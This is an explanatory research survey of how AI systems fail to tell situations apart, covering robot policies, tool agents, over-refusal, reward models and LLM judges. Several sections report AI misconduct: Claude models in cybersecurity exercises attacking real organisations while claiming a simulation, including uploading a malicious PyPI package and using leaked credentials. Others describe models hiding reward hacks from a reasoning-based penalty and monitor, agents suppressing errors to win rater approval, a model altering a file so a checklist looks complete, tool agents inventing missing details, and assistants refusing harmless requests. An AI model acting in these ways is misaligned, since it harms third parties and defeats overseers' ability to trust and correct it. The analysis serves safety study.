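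The third objective keeps the things an agent can control, because those reveal which action it took. It may drop things the agent can't control, even if they determine the reward. For example, a car's steering and pedals don't change the traffic lights, so a representation trained this way could leave out the lights' colour. Requiring the representation to predict the current reward as well isn't enough, because two states can give the same reward now but lead to different rewards later.

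The first objective avoids the problem because a representation that predicts everything predictable also predicts future reward. But that representation also has to keep predictable details that don't matter, such as the movement of clouds. Rakelly and colleagues assume unlimited accuracy and data that cover every state, so their proofs show what each objective allows under ideal conditions, and a real network might keep the traffic lights even when the objective allows it to discard them.

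### Robots that see only the current image

In robotics, the policy's input often omits the fact that would distinguish two situations. A vision-language-action policy receives camera images and a written instruction, and produces a short sequence of movements called a chunk. It then receives new images and produces the next chunk. If it receives only the current image each time, that image may not show what the robot was in the middle of doing.

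*IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) introduces AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated tasks for measuring this problem. In one task, a robot moves a slice of bread from a plate to a skillet and then back. The bread in the gripper looks much the same in both directions, but the robot's next step is different.

To check that the images were ambiguous, Lian and colleagues used a vision-language model to turn frames from the critical moments into vectors, and found each vector's five nearest neighbours. On average, 49.7% of these neighbours came from moments that needed a different next step. With a second model, the average was 51.3%. If there were two equally common next steps, picking neighbours at random would give about 50%.

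As with CLIP-blind pairs, this shows only that the images are similar overall. The gripper might be at a slightly different angle on the way back, and a trained probe might detect that. But a policy that received only the current image succeeded in just 9.0% of attempts. The table compares it with two policies that also received information from the previous 16 frames, or about half a second.

| What the robot has to know | Tasks | Current image only | Plus four sampled frames | Plus history encoder |
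|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is on the way out or back | 4 | 6.0% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| Where it picked up the object | 3 | 15.7% | 47.3% | 74.7% |
| Which hand is passing the object | 2 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| A brief cue or a label seen earlier | 3 | 8.7% | 18.7% | 31.3% |
| All tasks | 12 | 9.0% | 28.1% | 45.8% |

Adding the last four frames, which cover little more than a tenth of a second, raised success only to 10.4%, while adding four frames spread over the last 16 raised it to 28.1%. The history encoder, a network that condenses all 16 frames into a small set of vectors, raised it to 45.8%.

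Much of the original failure was therefore due to information lost at the input. The gain from 28.1% to 45.8% is harder to interpret. Both policies covered the same half second, which suggests that the policy with sampled frames received useful information it didn't use. But the encoder also received the frames that the sampling skipped, so some or all of the gain may come from those frames.

A memory can itself merge situations. Lian and colleagues tested MemoryVLA on tasks that require a robot to tell certain moments apart. This policy stores past observations and, when its memory is full, averages the most similar neighbouring entries. It succeeded in only 14.9% of attempts, and they suggest that the averaging may blend the moments it needs to distinguish.

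A policy whose input doesn't show which of several plans it is following may also switch between them. If it picks among M equally likely plans independently for each chunk of actions, two successive chunks follow different plans with probability 1 − 1/M. With two plans, that probability is one half, and the chance of following the same plan for five chunks in a row is 1 in 16. The robot may therefore make no progress even if each chunk is sensible on its own.

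Lian and colleagues gave a real two-armed robot four snacks to put in a bag. When it acted on only the current image, it could reach for one snack and then turn to another. It bagged an average of 1.20 snacks this way and 1.86 with the history encoder. It bagged all four in 3 of 50 attempts with the encoder and in none without it.

Even with the encoder, the policy failed in more than half of its attempts on AliasBench. Some of these failures probably still come from information lost at the input, because in the tasks with a brief cue or a label, the robot may have to act well after the relevant frame has left the window. Extending the window from 16 to 24 frames raised success on these tasks from 31.3% to 35.9%, but slightly lowered it on the there-and-back tasks and on handovers. Lian and colleagues report an overall average of 43.7% for the longer window, which weights the four task groups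 equally. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average is 46.2%, compared with 45.8% for the shorter window on the same weighting, so the two windows do about equally well.

The handovers don't fit this explanation, since a longer window didn't help. The policy may fail to use the information in the frames, or passing an object between two hands may be difficult. Telling the policy which hand should receive the object would help distinguish these possibilities. If it still dropped the object, the problem would be a lack of skill.

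More history can also hurt performance. In a standard test where the robot puts a spoon on a towel, the current image shows nearly everything the robot needs, and the history encoder lowered the success rate from 83.0% to 70.8%.

### Robots that don't follow the instruction

A robot can also have the information it needs and still go to the wrong object. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, placed five objects on a simulated table and told a robot which one to grasp. In training, each object appeared in three of five regions. They then tested the robot with objects in the two regions where those objects had not appeared during training.

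With familiar pairings of object and region, the robot's arm ended up within 5 cm of the right object every time and was holding it in 44% of attempts. With new pairings, these figures fell to 2% and 0%. The robot still grasped some object in 31% of attempts, compared with 57% with familiar pairings, so it had kept part of its grasping skill but no longer used it on the object it was told to pick up.

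The robot received the instruction in both cases, and a longer history wouldn't have helped. The instruction must have influenced the arm in the familiar cases. Without a probe, we can't say whether the network failed to represent where the named object was, or represented it but moved the arm elsewhere. Distribution shift is also involved, because the robot had no examples of the new pairings.

More data didn't solve the problem when objects could appear anywhere on the table. After 100,000 demonstrations, the same policy succeeded in 2% of attempts. It grasped anything in only 12%, which means that many of its failures came from a basic inability to grasp objects.

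### Tool agents that make up a missing detail

This kind of failure is easier to see in language agents, because they often write down their reasoning before they act. A tool agent is a language model that can call programs, for example to book a flight or change an account setting. If the user leaves out a detail that the program requires, the agent should ask for it.

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on matched pairs of requests, one with a required detail and one without. The model called the right program about 97% of the time when the detail was included. When the detail was missing, the model noted this in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for it in only 65%.

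In one example, a user asked to set up two-factor authentication but didn't give a phone number. The model's reasoning ended with the decision to ask for it, but the model then called the program with +1234567890, a number that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

When the model's reasoning identified a missing detail and included a plan to ask or take some other step first, the model still made the call 17.4% of the time. In 9.9% of the responses where the reasoning identified a missing detail, the plan was to go ahead without it.

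These are clear cases of a distinction lost in use. The model has written the distinction into its own context, so no probe is needed to show that it is available when the model produces the call. The model still acts as it would if the user had supplied the detail.

One likely cause is that few training examples require anything other than an immediate tool call. Lu and colleagues estimate that about 87% of the examples in two common tool-use datasets require one, while only 1–3% require a question to the user. An agent trained on such data loses little by always calling the tool immediately, just as the robot with the boxes loses little by always being rough.

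Lu and colleagues therefore built training data with more varied situations, many of them in matched pairs. They also added a reward for each token y that the model writes:

r = log π₀(y | actual situation) − log π₀(y | paired situation),

where π₀ is the original model, and the reward can't go above 1 or below −1. When scoring, π₀ also receives a description of the right steps for each situation. A token that fits the actual situation better than its pair gets a positive reward. Words that would fit either equally well get a reward near zero. The method thus rewards the model specifically for responding to the difference.

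After this training, when the model recognised that a detail was missing, it asked for it in 83.2% of responses, up from 68.8%. The share of calls it made after deciding to wait fell from 17.4% to 4.5%. When the detail was present, it made the call almost as well as before.

On a separate test with no tool available, the original model invented one 59.8% of the time. Training on the new data with rewards only for completing the task raised this to 62.2%, even though the model got better at multi-step tasks. With the additional reward, the rate fell to 56.1%, so the full method corrected only part of the problem.

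### Assistants that refuse harmless requests

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them refuse harmless ones that look similar, as *Blind Refusal* (2026) explains. An assistant might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 safe prompts of this kind, according to *Narration-of-Thought* (2026). Some use figurative language or words with a harmless second meaning.

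Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models thousands of prompts from ten public benchmarks and found that the models now score close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal benchmarks. The models may still have learned to recognise the kind of prompt in these benchmarks without learning the more general distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They don't refuse whole topics, though. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, as requests for explanations of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time.

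A refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model has merged harmless and harmful requests. A model that refuses 30% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones clearly distinguishes many of them. Testing it on matched pairs of one harmless and one harmful request would show which ones it treats alike.

Where the distinction between harmful and harmless requests is lost depends on the request. If the text makes a harmless meaning clear, the model's input contains the information needed to draw the distinction. Jordan cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model could therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which would be a loss in use.

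Some providers also run a classifier, separate from the language model, that can block a request. Jordan logged these blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Probing or retraining the language model would not affect these blocks.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the right response. A novelist and a poisoner could send the same question about toxins, and nothing in the input would distinguish them. The model then has to choose one response for both, and refusing may be the better choice if the possible harm is great enough.

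The wording of refusals in the training data also seems to matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models comply with more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones when these refusals give a reason without a statement of refusal, or respond to the specific request. This may be another effect of different prompts sharing an output. If the correct response to every harmful prompt begins with the same apology, a model can learn to produce the apology without representing what was wrong with each prompt.

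*Blind Refusal* describes a different kind of case, in which models refuse to help people get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such a model treats these rules the same as rules that deserve obedience. But the requests do involve breaking a rule, and people may disagree about whether the assistant should help, so whether the merging is harmful depends on a moral judgement.

### Real systems treated as simulations

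In the hardest case to classify, models attacked real computer systems while describing them as simulated. Anthropic had given its Claude models cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic initially thought this happened because the models believed the targets were part of the exercise. In an assessment that September, it added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

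In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout the incident that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic ran two tests that help locate the failure. In the first, it showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely than the model in the incident to interpret the evidence as coming from a real system. So the evidence had reached the model in a form it could interpret.

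In the second, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible real harm more often, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The second test points to a loss in use, because the edits changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did. This fits some of its original reasoning, in which it noticed signs that it was on the real internet and remarked that its next step would work either way. The first test leaves open the possibility that the long transcript, which began with a false statement that there was no internet access, changed how the model represented each new piece of evidence. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity provides only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident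 than its internal state.

Even if the model truly believed the systems were probably simulated, it shouldn't have attacked them. Suppose that attacking a real system is 100 times as bad as abandoning an exercise needlessly. By the formula for the boxes of glass, the model should stop once the chance that the system is real exceeds 1 in 101. A model that continues when the chance is much higher is either ignoring its uncertainty or giving too little weight to the harm. Anthropic calls giving too little weight to the harm recklessness, and better information about the surroundings wouldn't necessarily fix it.

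Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company had agreed to take part in the exercise, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. It therefore merged an authorised attack with an unauthorised one. Some of the distinction was missing from the input, since the prompt didn't say which systems were off limits. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. It could have looked for such clues itself, but it almost never questioned its assumption.

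An internal research model did investigate whether the internet was real. After testing this for a long time, it concluded that it was on a complete replica. Later it realised its mistake and stopped at once. But when Anthropic reran the model from parts of the transcript, it usually carried on with the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result can't show whether they would stop if the systems were real.

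The model's mistake could also spread to the system checking it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated and no real harm was taking place.

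## Reward models: what raters could not see and what the model ignores

A policy that can tell two situations apart may still learn to treat them alike if its reward doesn't distinguish them. In RLHF, a difference between a good output and a bad one can be lost at two stages. The raters may be unable to see it, or they may see it but the reward model gives it no weight. A better reward model helps only in the second case, because even one that predicts the raters' choices perfectly will miss the differences they couldn't see.

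### Raters who see only a log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches when raters see only part of what happened. In its main example, an agent must install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages by adding a few characters to its command. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

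The rater sees only a log of messages. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. Or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, which is worth 1 − 6 = −5. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, the log's expected value to the rater is −2.

If the installation works half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

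| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and shows any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

The best option is to show any error, but RLHF selects the third option, which hides errors. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good each outcome looks to the rater, and hiding errors looks best. This happens even though the rater suspects a hidden failure half the time and dislikes it more than an open one. RLHF stops favoring this option only when a silent log looks worse to the rater than a visible failure, which requires the rater to be more than 5/6 sure that silence means a hidden failure.

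A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should now stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping produces the same silent log as a hidden failure, so the rater values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows the rater that the agent isn't hiding one.

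Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. To define them, let G(s) be the true return of a course of events s, and let G_obs(s) be the return that the rater expects after seeing the log. The rater's overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Compared with the best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is larger and it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is smaller but it is actually worse. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

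Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must occur when RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly optimal and the optimal policy isn't the one that looks best. The policy RLHF picks then looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than the optimal policy's. That gap equals the average of E⁺ − E⁻, so it can be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

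A second example shows that an agent can look better than it is without hiding anything. The agent earns 1 for installing Python, then another 5 if it installs NumPy successfully or −1 if that installation fails. By default the log records only errors, so a log with no errors can mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried to install it. If the rater is 90% confident that it installed successfully, an agent that never tries looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Trying with the default log looks worth only 2.75 on average, because half the attempts fail with a visible error and total 0. RLHF therefore teaches the agent not to try, which earns 1, even though trying earns 3 on average.

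If the rater is only 10% confident that an installation with no output worked, the agent learns to turn on a long log because the log shows that it did, even though the rater doesn't want to read it.

In each example, the agent has all the information about its own actions. Only the rater cannot tell the two cases apart, and more care would not help, because the rater's log is the same in both.

The theorem assumes that a given course of events always produces the same log, and that the rater's beliefs don't depend on which policy the agent follows. If the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, their estimate of the policy's quality would be correct on average. For example, a rater who knew that the agent always hides its errors would not take a log that shows no errors as evidence that none occurred. But the policy changes during training, so raters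 would have to keep updating their beliefs about it.

### Approval without correctness

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects several similar failures from experiments. In one from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but this looked like a grasp, so the raters approved.

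In a later experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to go to the ghost. Denison and colleagues found that a language model would alter a file to make a checklist look complete, without its simulated evaluator knowing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the closest test of ordinary RLHF. People with limited time or expertise judged computer programs and answers to questions. In some settings, training on human approval didn't make the outputs more correct but made people more likely to accept wrong ones.

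Approval can rise even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, both before and after training. Before training, raters accept 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. After training, they accept 45 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Approval rises from 60% to 72%, and the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, rises from 30% to 54%.

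Lang and colleagues' theory predicts something close to this. If each answer is either right or wrong and raters are sure of their verdicts, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that raters wrongly accept, and the average underestimation error is the share they wrongly reject. When approval rises but correctness doesn't, wrongful acceptances must go up, wrongful rejections must go down, or both. Wen and colleagues found more wrongful acceptances but not fewer wrongful rejections.

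However, the raters in that experiment may have had the evidence that an answer was wrong in front of them and lacked the time or skill to find it, which is closer to a loss in use. More time, better tools or an expert could help them, while the rater with the log needs a different log that includes the missing evidence.

### What remains unknown when developers know the raters' beliefs

RLHF usually treats a rater's choices as judgments of what actually happened. If developers knew what the rater believed had happened, they could treat the choices as judgments of that instead. For example, when the rater approves of the robot hand in front of the ball because it seems to be grasping it, developers could conclude that grasping is good and reward actual grasping.

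Lang and colleagues analyse what developers can learn about the reward from a rater's choices between logs, assuming that the developers know the rater's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. The choices then determine how good each log looks to the rater, which is the average reward over the events that could have produced the log, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Any change to the reward that leaves all these averages the same also leaves every choice the same, so no amount of such feedback can rule it out. They call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*.

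In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both kinds of success have a true reward of 10. If the rater thinks them equally likely, a reward of 0 for ordinary success and 20 for success with suppressed errors has the same average, so it fits the rater's choices equally well. Under this reward, with the installation working half the time, showing errors would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5 and suppressing them 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8. An agent trained on it would suppress errors even if the developers had modelled the rater perfectly.

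The ambiguity vanishes in the NumPy example because only one log is ambiguous, and the rewards the rater reveals through the other logs determine the reward for each of its two explanations. Whether the rater's merging of different cases does lasting damage therefore depends on what else the rater sees.

Lang and colleagues used a simulated rater to test two versions of each example. Standard RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four cases. Taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the right policy in three, but failed in the version of the CUDA example where installation works half the time. Some ambiguity also remained in the other CUDA version, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

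Raters don't hold a probability for every possible course of events, though, and nobody could list them all, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. In one of their examples, a rater judges pieces of code by whether they are valid and simple, and whether they contain syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. One piece is valid but has a vulnerability that the rater misses. If the rater doesn't recognise a vulnerability in any of the other pieces either, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the true reward does.

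Developers can resolve this by adding one piece of code in which the rater does notice a vulnerability. Suppose the rater gives 2 points to the code with the missed vulnerability, and −3 to code that is the same except for a vulnerability the rater spots. A vulnerability must then count for −5, so the corrected score for the first piece is also 2 − 5 = −3. Developers can now make this correction even though the rater still misjudges the first piece.

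This correction works only if the developers know that the rater missed something, so they need another way to detect vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to describe both what happened and what the rater believed. The description must be rich enough to express whatever the rater values and believes, and it must leave no ambiguity, but it need not match the rater's own concepts. The proposal is theoretical, and they present no experiment testing it on real raters.

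### A penalty that silence could avoid

An automated grader can miss the same things a rater misses. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model.

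According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

A penalty based on what a model's reasoning mentions treats avoiding a shortcut the same as taking it without mentioning it. The model escapes the penalty in both cases, but it gets any reward from the shortcut only by taking it.

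Suppose the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in hacks, so that 100 hacks at the start become 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks then rise from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fall only from about 89 to about 80. A developer who monitored the run by counting hacking terms would have seen a large improvement, even though total hacks had increased and unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled.

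Google compared this with a similar run in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which can happen in reinforcement learning without any penalty on reasoning.

Google could afterwards count the hacks the model hadn't mentioned, so the solutions must have contained some evidence of them. A grader that looked for this evidence could have told whether the model had avoided a shortcut or hidden one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Not penalising the reasoning doesn't make the reward detect more hacks, but it keeps the reasoning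 useful to people looking for them.

### Do reward models read the question?

A reward model can also fail to use a distinction that is present in its input. At the very least, it should use the question, since the same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

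They had a language model write N solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N selection. They then repeated the selection with the question removed from the reward model's input, and again with the solutions paired with the wrong questions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four problem sets. Some of the reward models score a solution step by step, and others score it as a whole.

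| Reward model | N | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, by step | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, by step | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, as a whole | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, by step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question lowered the smallest reward model's result by only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that people have overstated the role of understanding the problem.

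The first row is weak evidence for this because selection with the question improved the result by only 2.1 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points, or about a fifth. In the third row, selection with the question improved the result by 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3 points. Most of the gain remained without the question, but the loss is hard to call negligible.

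The last column shows that the question clearly affects which solutions both Llama models and the larger Skywork model pick. With the wrong question, the Llama models did slightly worse than no selection, and the Skywork model lost nearly all of its gain. A model that ignored the question would pick the same solutions whatever question it received.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in a question with random ones and left the solution unchanged. Of the three changes to the question, this moved the scores most, especially on a set of school-level word problems. A good reward model should react, since a solution that was right for the old numbers is usually wrong for the new ones. The published results show how far the scores moved but not in which direction. Ideally, scores would fall for solutions that had been correct and stay low for those that were already wrong.

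A missing question may do so little damage because solutions tend to repeat the information in it. For example, a solution that begins "12 apples at $3 each cost 12 × 3 = $36" contains everything needed to check the arithmetic. All the candidates also answer the same question, so the reward model can often identify the best one by detecting mistakes in the working.

This fails when a solution is coherent but answers a different question. If the apples cost $2 each, the same solution is wrong, though every step follows from the one before. A reward model can't detect the mistake without seeing the question, and it will still miss it if it sees the question but checks only the working. The results suggest that these reward models compare the solution with the question, but they don't show how reliably the models catch a single misread number in an otherwise normal problem.

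### Tying the score to the prompt

Ordinary training on comparisons only indirectly encourages a reward model to use the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels out. If the better answer is usually also the more coherent or polished one, a model can predict most choices from the answers alone.

Matched pairs can remove this option. Take two questions, x about apples at $3 and x′ about apples at $2, and two solutions, y with the answer $36 and y′ with the answer $24. The right scores satisfy

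r(x, y) > r(x, y′) and r(x′, y′) > r(x′, y).

Suppose the score is the sum of a term for the question and a term for the solution, r(x, y) = b(x) + a(y). The first condition then requires a(y) > a(y′) and the second requires a(y′) > a(y), so both cannot hold. A reward model can satisfy both conditions only if its score depends on how the solution fits the question. Including both comparisons in the training data therefore penalises any model that ignores this fit.

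The same four combinations make a good test. A reward model that ignores the question gets exactly one of the two comparisons right, so a pair should count as correct only if the model gets both right, as with CLIP and the left–right photos. A test with unrelated questions is much easier, because a model can reject a solution about apples to a question about trains without reading any numbers.

Matched pairs are equally useful for detecting a reward model that relies on style. If the better answer is also the more polished one in 90% of ordinary comparisons, a reward model that scores only polish will be right 90% of the time. Accuracy on those comparisons alone can't distinguish it from a model that makes occasional mistakes about truth. On pairs where only one answer is true, the polish-only model will do no better than guessing if both answers are equally polished, and it will always be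 wrong if the false answer is more polished.

Xu and colleagues recommend adding counterfactual tasks to training, where a change in the problem should change the verdict. Another option is to compare the score an answer gets for its own prompt with the score it gets for a matched one:

r(x, y) − r(x′, y).

The subtraction removes the part of the score that the answer would get under either prompt, leaving only the part it gets for fitting this one. *StateAlign* (2026), which taught tool agents to ask for missing details, adds a reward of the same form but uses the probability of each token instead of the score.

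The difference works better as an addition to the ordinary score than as a replacement for it, because some qualities matter for any prompt. Clear writing would cancel out in the subtraction, and so would the harm of a dangerous instruction that is equally harmful in both cases. The choice of x′ also matters. If x and x′ differ only in the name of a person in the problem, the pair would teach the model to react to something irrelevant, which is splitting.

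None of these methods recovers information that the raters never saw. A reward model that takes the full log as input can agree with the raters on every matched pair they judged correctly and still reward an agent for hiding errors.

### Why optimisation exploits merged classes

A reward model that gives some true and false answers the same score can cause a model to give many more false answers, even though the reward model doesn't favour them.

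Recall that RLHF maximises the expected score minus τ times the policy's distance from its starting point. The policy that does this best is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its score. Two answers with equal scores get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the original model. But if their shared score is high, both become more likely, and the other answers as a group become less likely.

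Suppose the reward model gives 1 to polished answers and 0 to plain ones, whether or not they are true. With τ = 0.5, polished answers get a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. The shares might then change as follows:

| Type of answer | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 0 | 60% | 17% |
| Polished and true | 1 | 10% | 21% |
| Polished and false | 1 | 30% | 62% |

The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.83, while the share of true answers falls from 70% to 38%. This happens because the reward model moves the policy towards polished answers, of which only one in four is true, both before and after the shift. The reward model merges true and false polished answers into one class, and it never scores a false answer higher than an equally polished true one.

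Best-of-N selection has the same effect. With enough candidates, at least one will almost certainly be polished, and the reward model doesn't distinguish true polished answers from false ones. The chance that the selected answer is true approaches 25%, and generating more candidates doesn't improve it.

The outcome depends on what the original model does. If polished answers had been true more often than plain ones, the same training would have raised the share of true answers. A merged class is dangerous when it scores high and contains many bad outputs, or when training can make the bad ones more common within it.

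Even a small length penalty can reduce the share of true answers among polished ones, because checking a fact may take extra steps. If being true lowers an answer's score by c points, training multiplies the ratio of true to false polished answers by exp(−c/τ), where a smaller τ means stronger optimization of the score. With c = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the ratio falls from 1:3 to about 1:8. As τ approaches zero, the share of true answers approaches zero for any positive c.

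Optimisation can therefore favour bad outputs without searching for the reward model's blind spots. Outputs in a merged class get the same reward, so if the bad ones have any other advantage, training favours them. The agent that skips NumPy avoids the risk of a visible error, and the model that doesn't mention its shortcuts keeps the reward they earn. But if inventing a convincing source takes more work than finding a real one, the same pressure favours honesty.

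A reward model that barely distinguishes true answers from false ones can still protect the true ones. If it scores true answers higher by a small margin δ, training changes the ratio of true to false answers by a factor of exp((δ − c)/τ), which favours the true ones whenever δ is larger than c. Under strong optimisation, even a small difference in score can have a large effect, as long as the difference is real and not noise. So it matters whether two scores are exactly equal or only close, and even a weak check for truth can be worth adding.

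### Rewarding the means as an end

A reward function can mislead an agent without aliasing any states. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund et al.) describes reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. The paper gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture makes an agent that maximises the reward do very badly at what people actually want.

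In the corridor with the key and the door, suppose that opening the door is worth 1 and ends the task, and that the key is useful only for opening it. A rater who watches the agent pick up the key may approve, because it is a step towards the door. If the reward model turns this approval into a reward of 0.1 each time the agent picks up the key, and the agent can also put it down, the agent can get more reward by repeatedly picking up the key and putting it down than by opening the door.

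With γ = 0.99 and the door ten steps from the key, picking up the key and going to the door earns 0.1 + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.0. Picking up the key, dropping it and picking it up again every two steps earns

0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 5.0.

The agent that maximises this reward never opens the door. A bonus of just 0.02 would be enough to produce the same result.

In this case the rater sees everything, and the reward model can distinguish an agent with the key from one without it, and an open door from a closed one, but it rewards the wrong thing. A fuller log, a prompt-dependent score or a more detailed representation wouldn't change the agent's plan. To change it, the developers would have to stop rewarding the key itself, or reward only progress towards the door and subtract that reward when the agent drops the key.

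The two errors can look the same, because in both the agent earns a high reward while doing something useless. To tell them apart, we can replace the bad outcome with the good one, keep the reward model's input as similar as possible, and check whether the reward changes. If it stays the same, the reward model has merged the two outcomes. If it changes but favours the wrong outcome, the reward model distinguishes them but values them wrongly.

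## LLM judges: what they are shown and what they do with it

An LLM judge may accept a bad answer because its input lacked the evidence against that answer, or because it gave the evidence too little weight.

### When a judge's input is sufficient

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. But one of them gave a range of prices per square foot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judge only the answer, and it found nothing wrong in three separate runs. The same judge found the error when they added the passages.

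The answer is wrong, but it would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned prices. A judge that sees only the answer can't distinguish these two cases, so any fixed verdict is wrong in one of them.

Kumar and colleagues state the general condition as follows. Let w be everything the answer has to respect, such as source passages or an instruction. Let a(y, w) be the correct verdict on answer y given w, and let h(w) be what the judge receives of w. The judge's input is adequate if

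h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every answer y.

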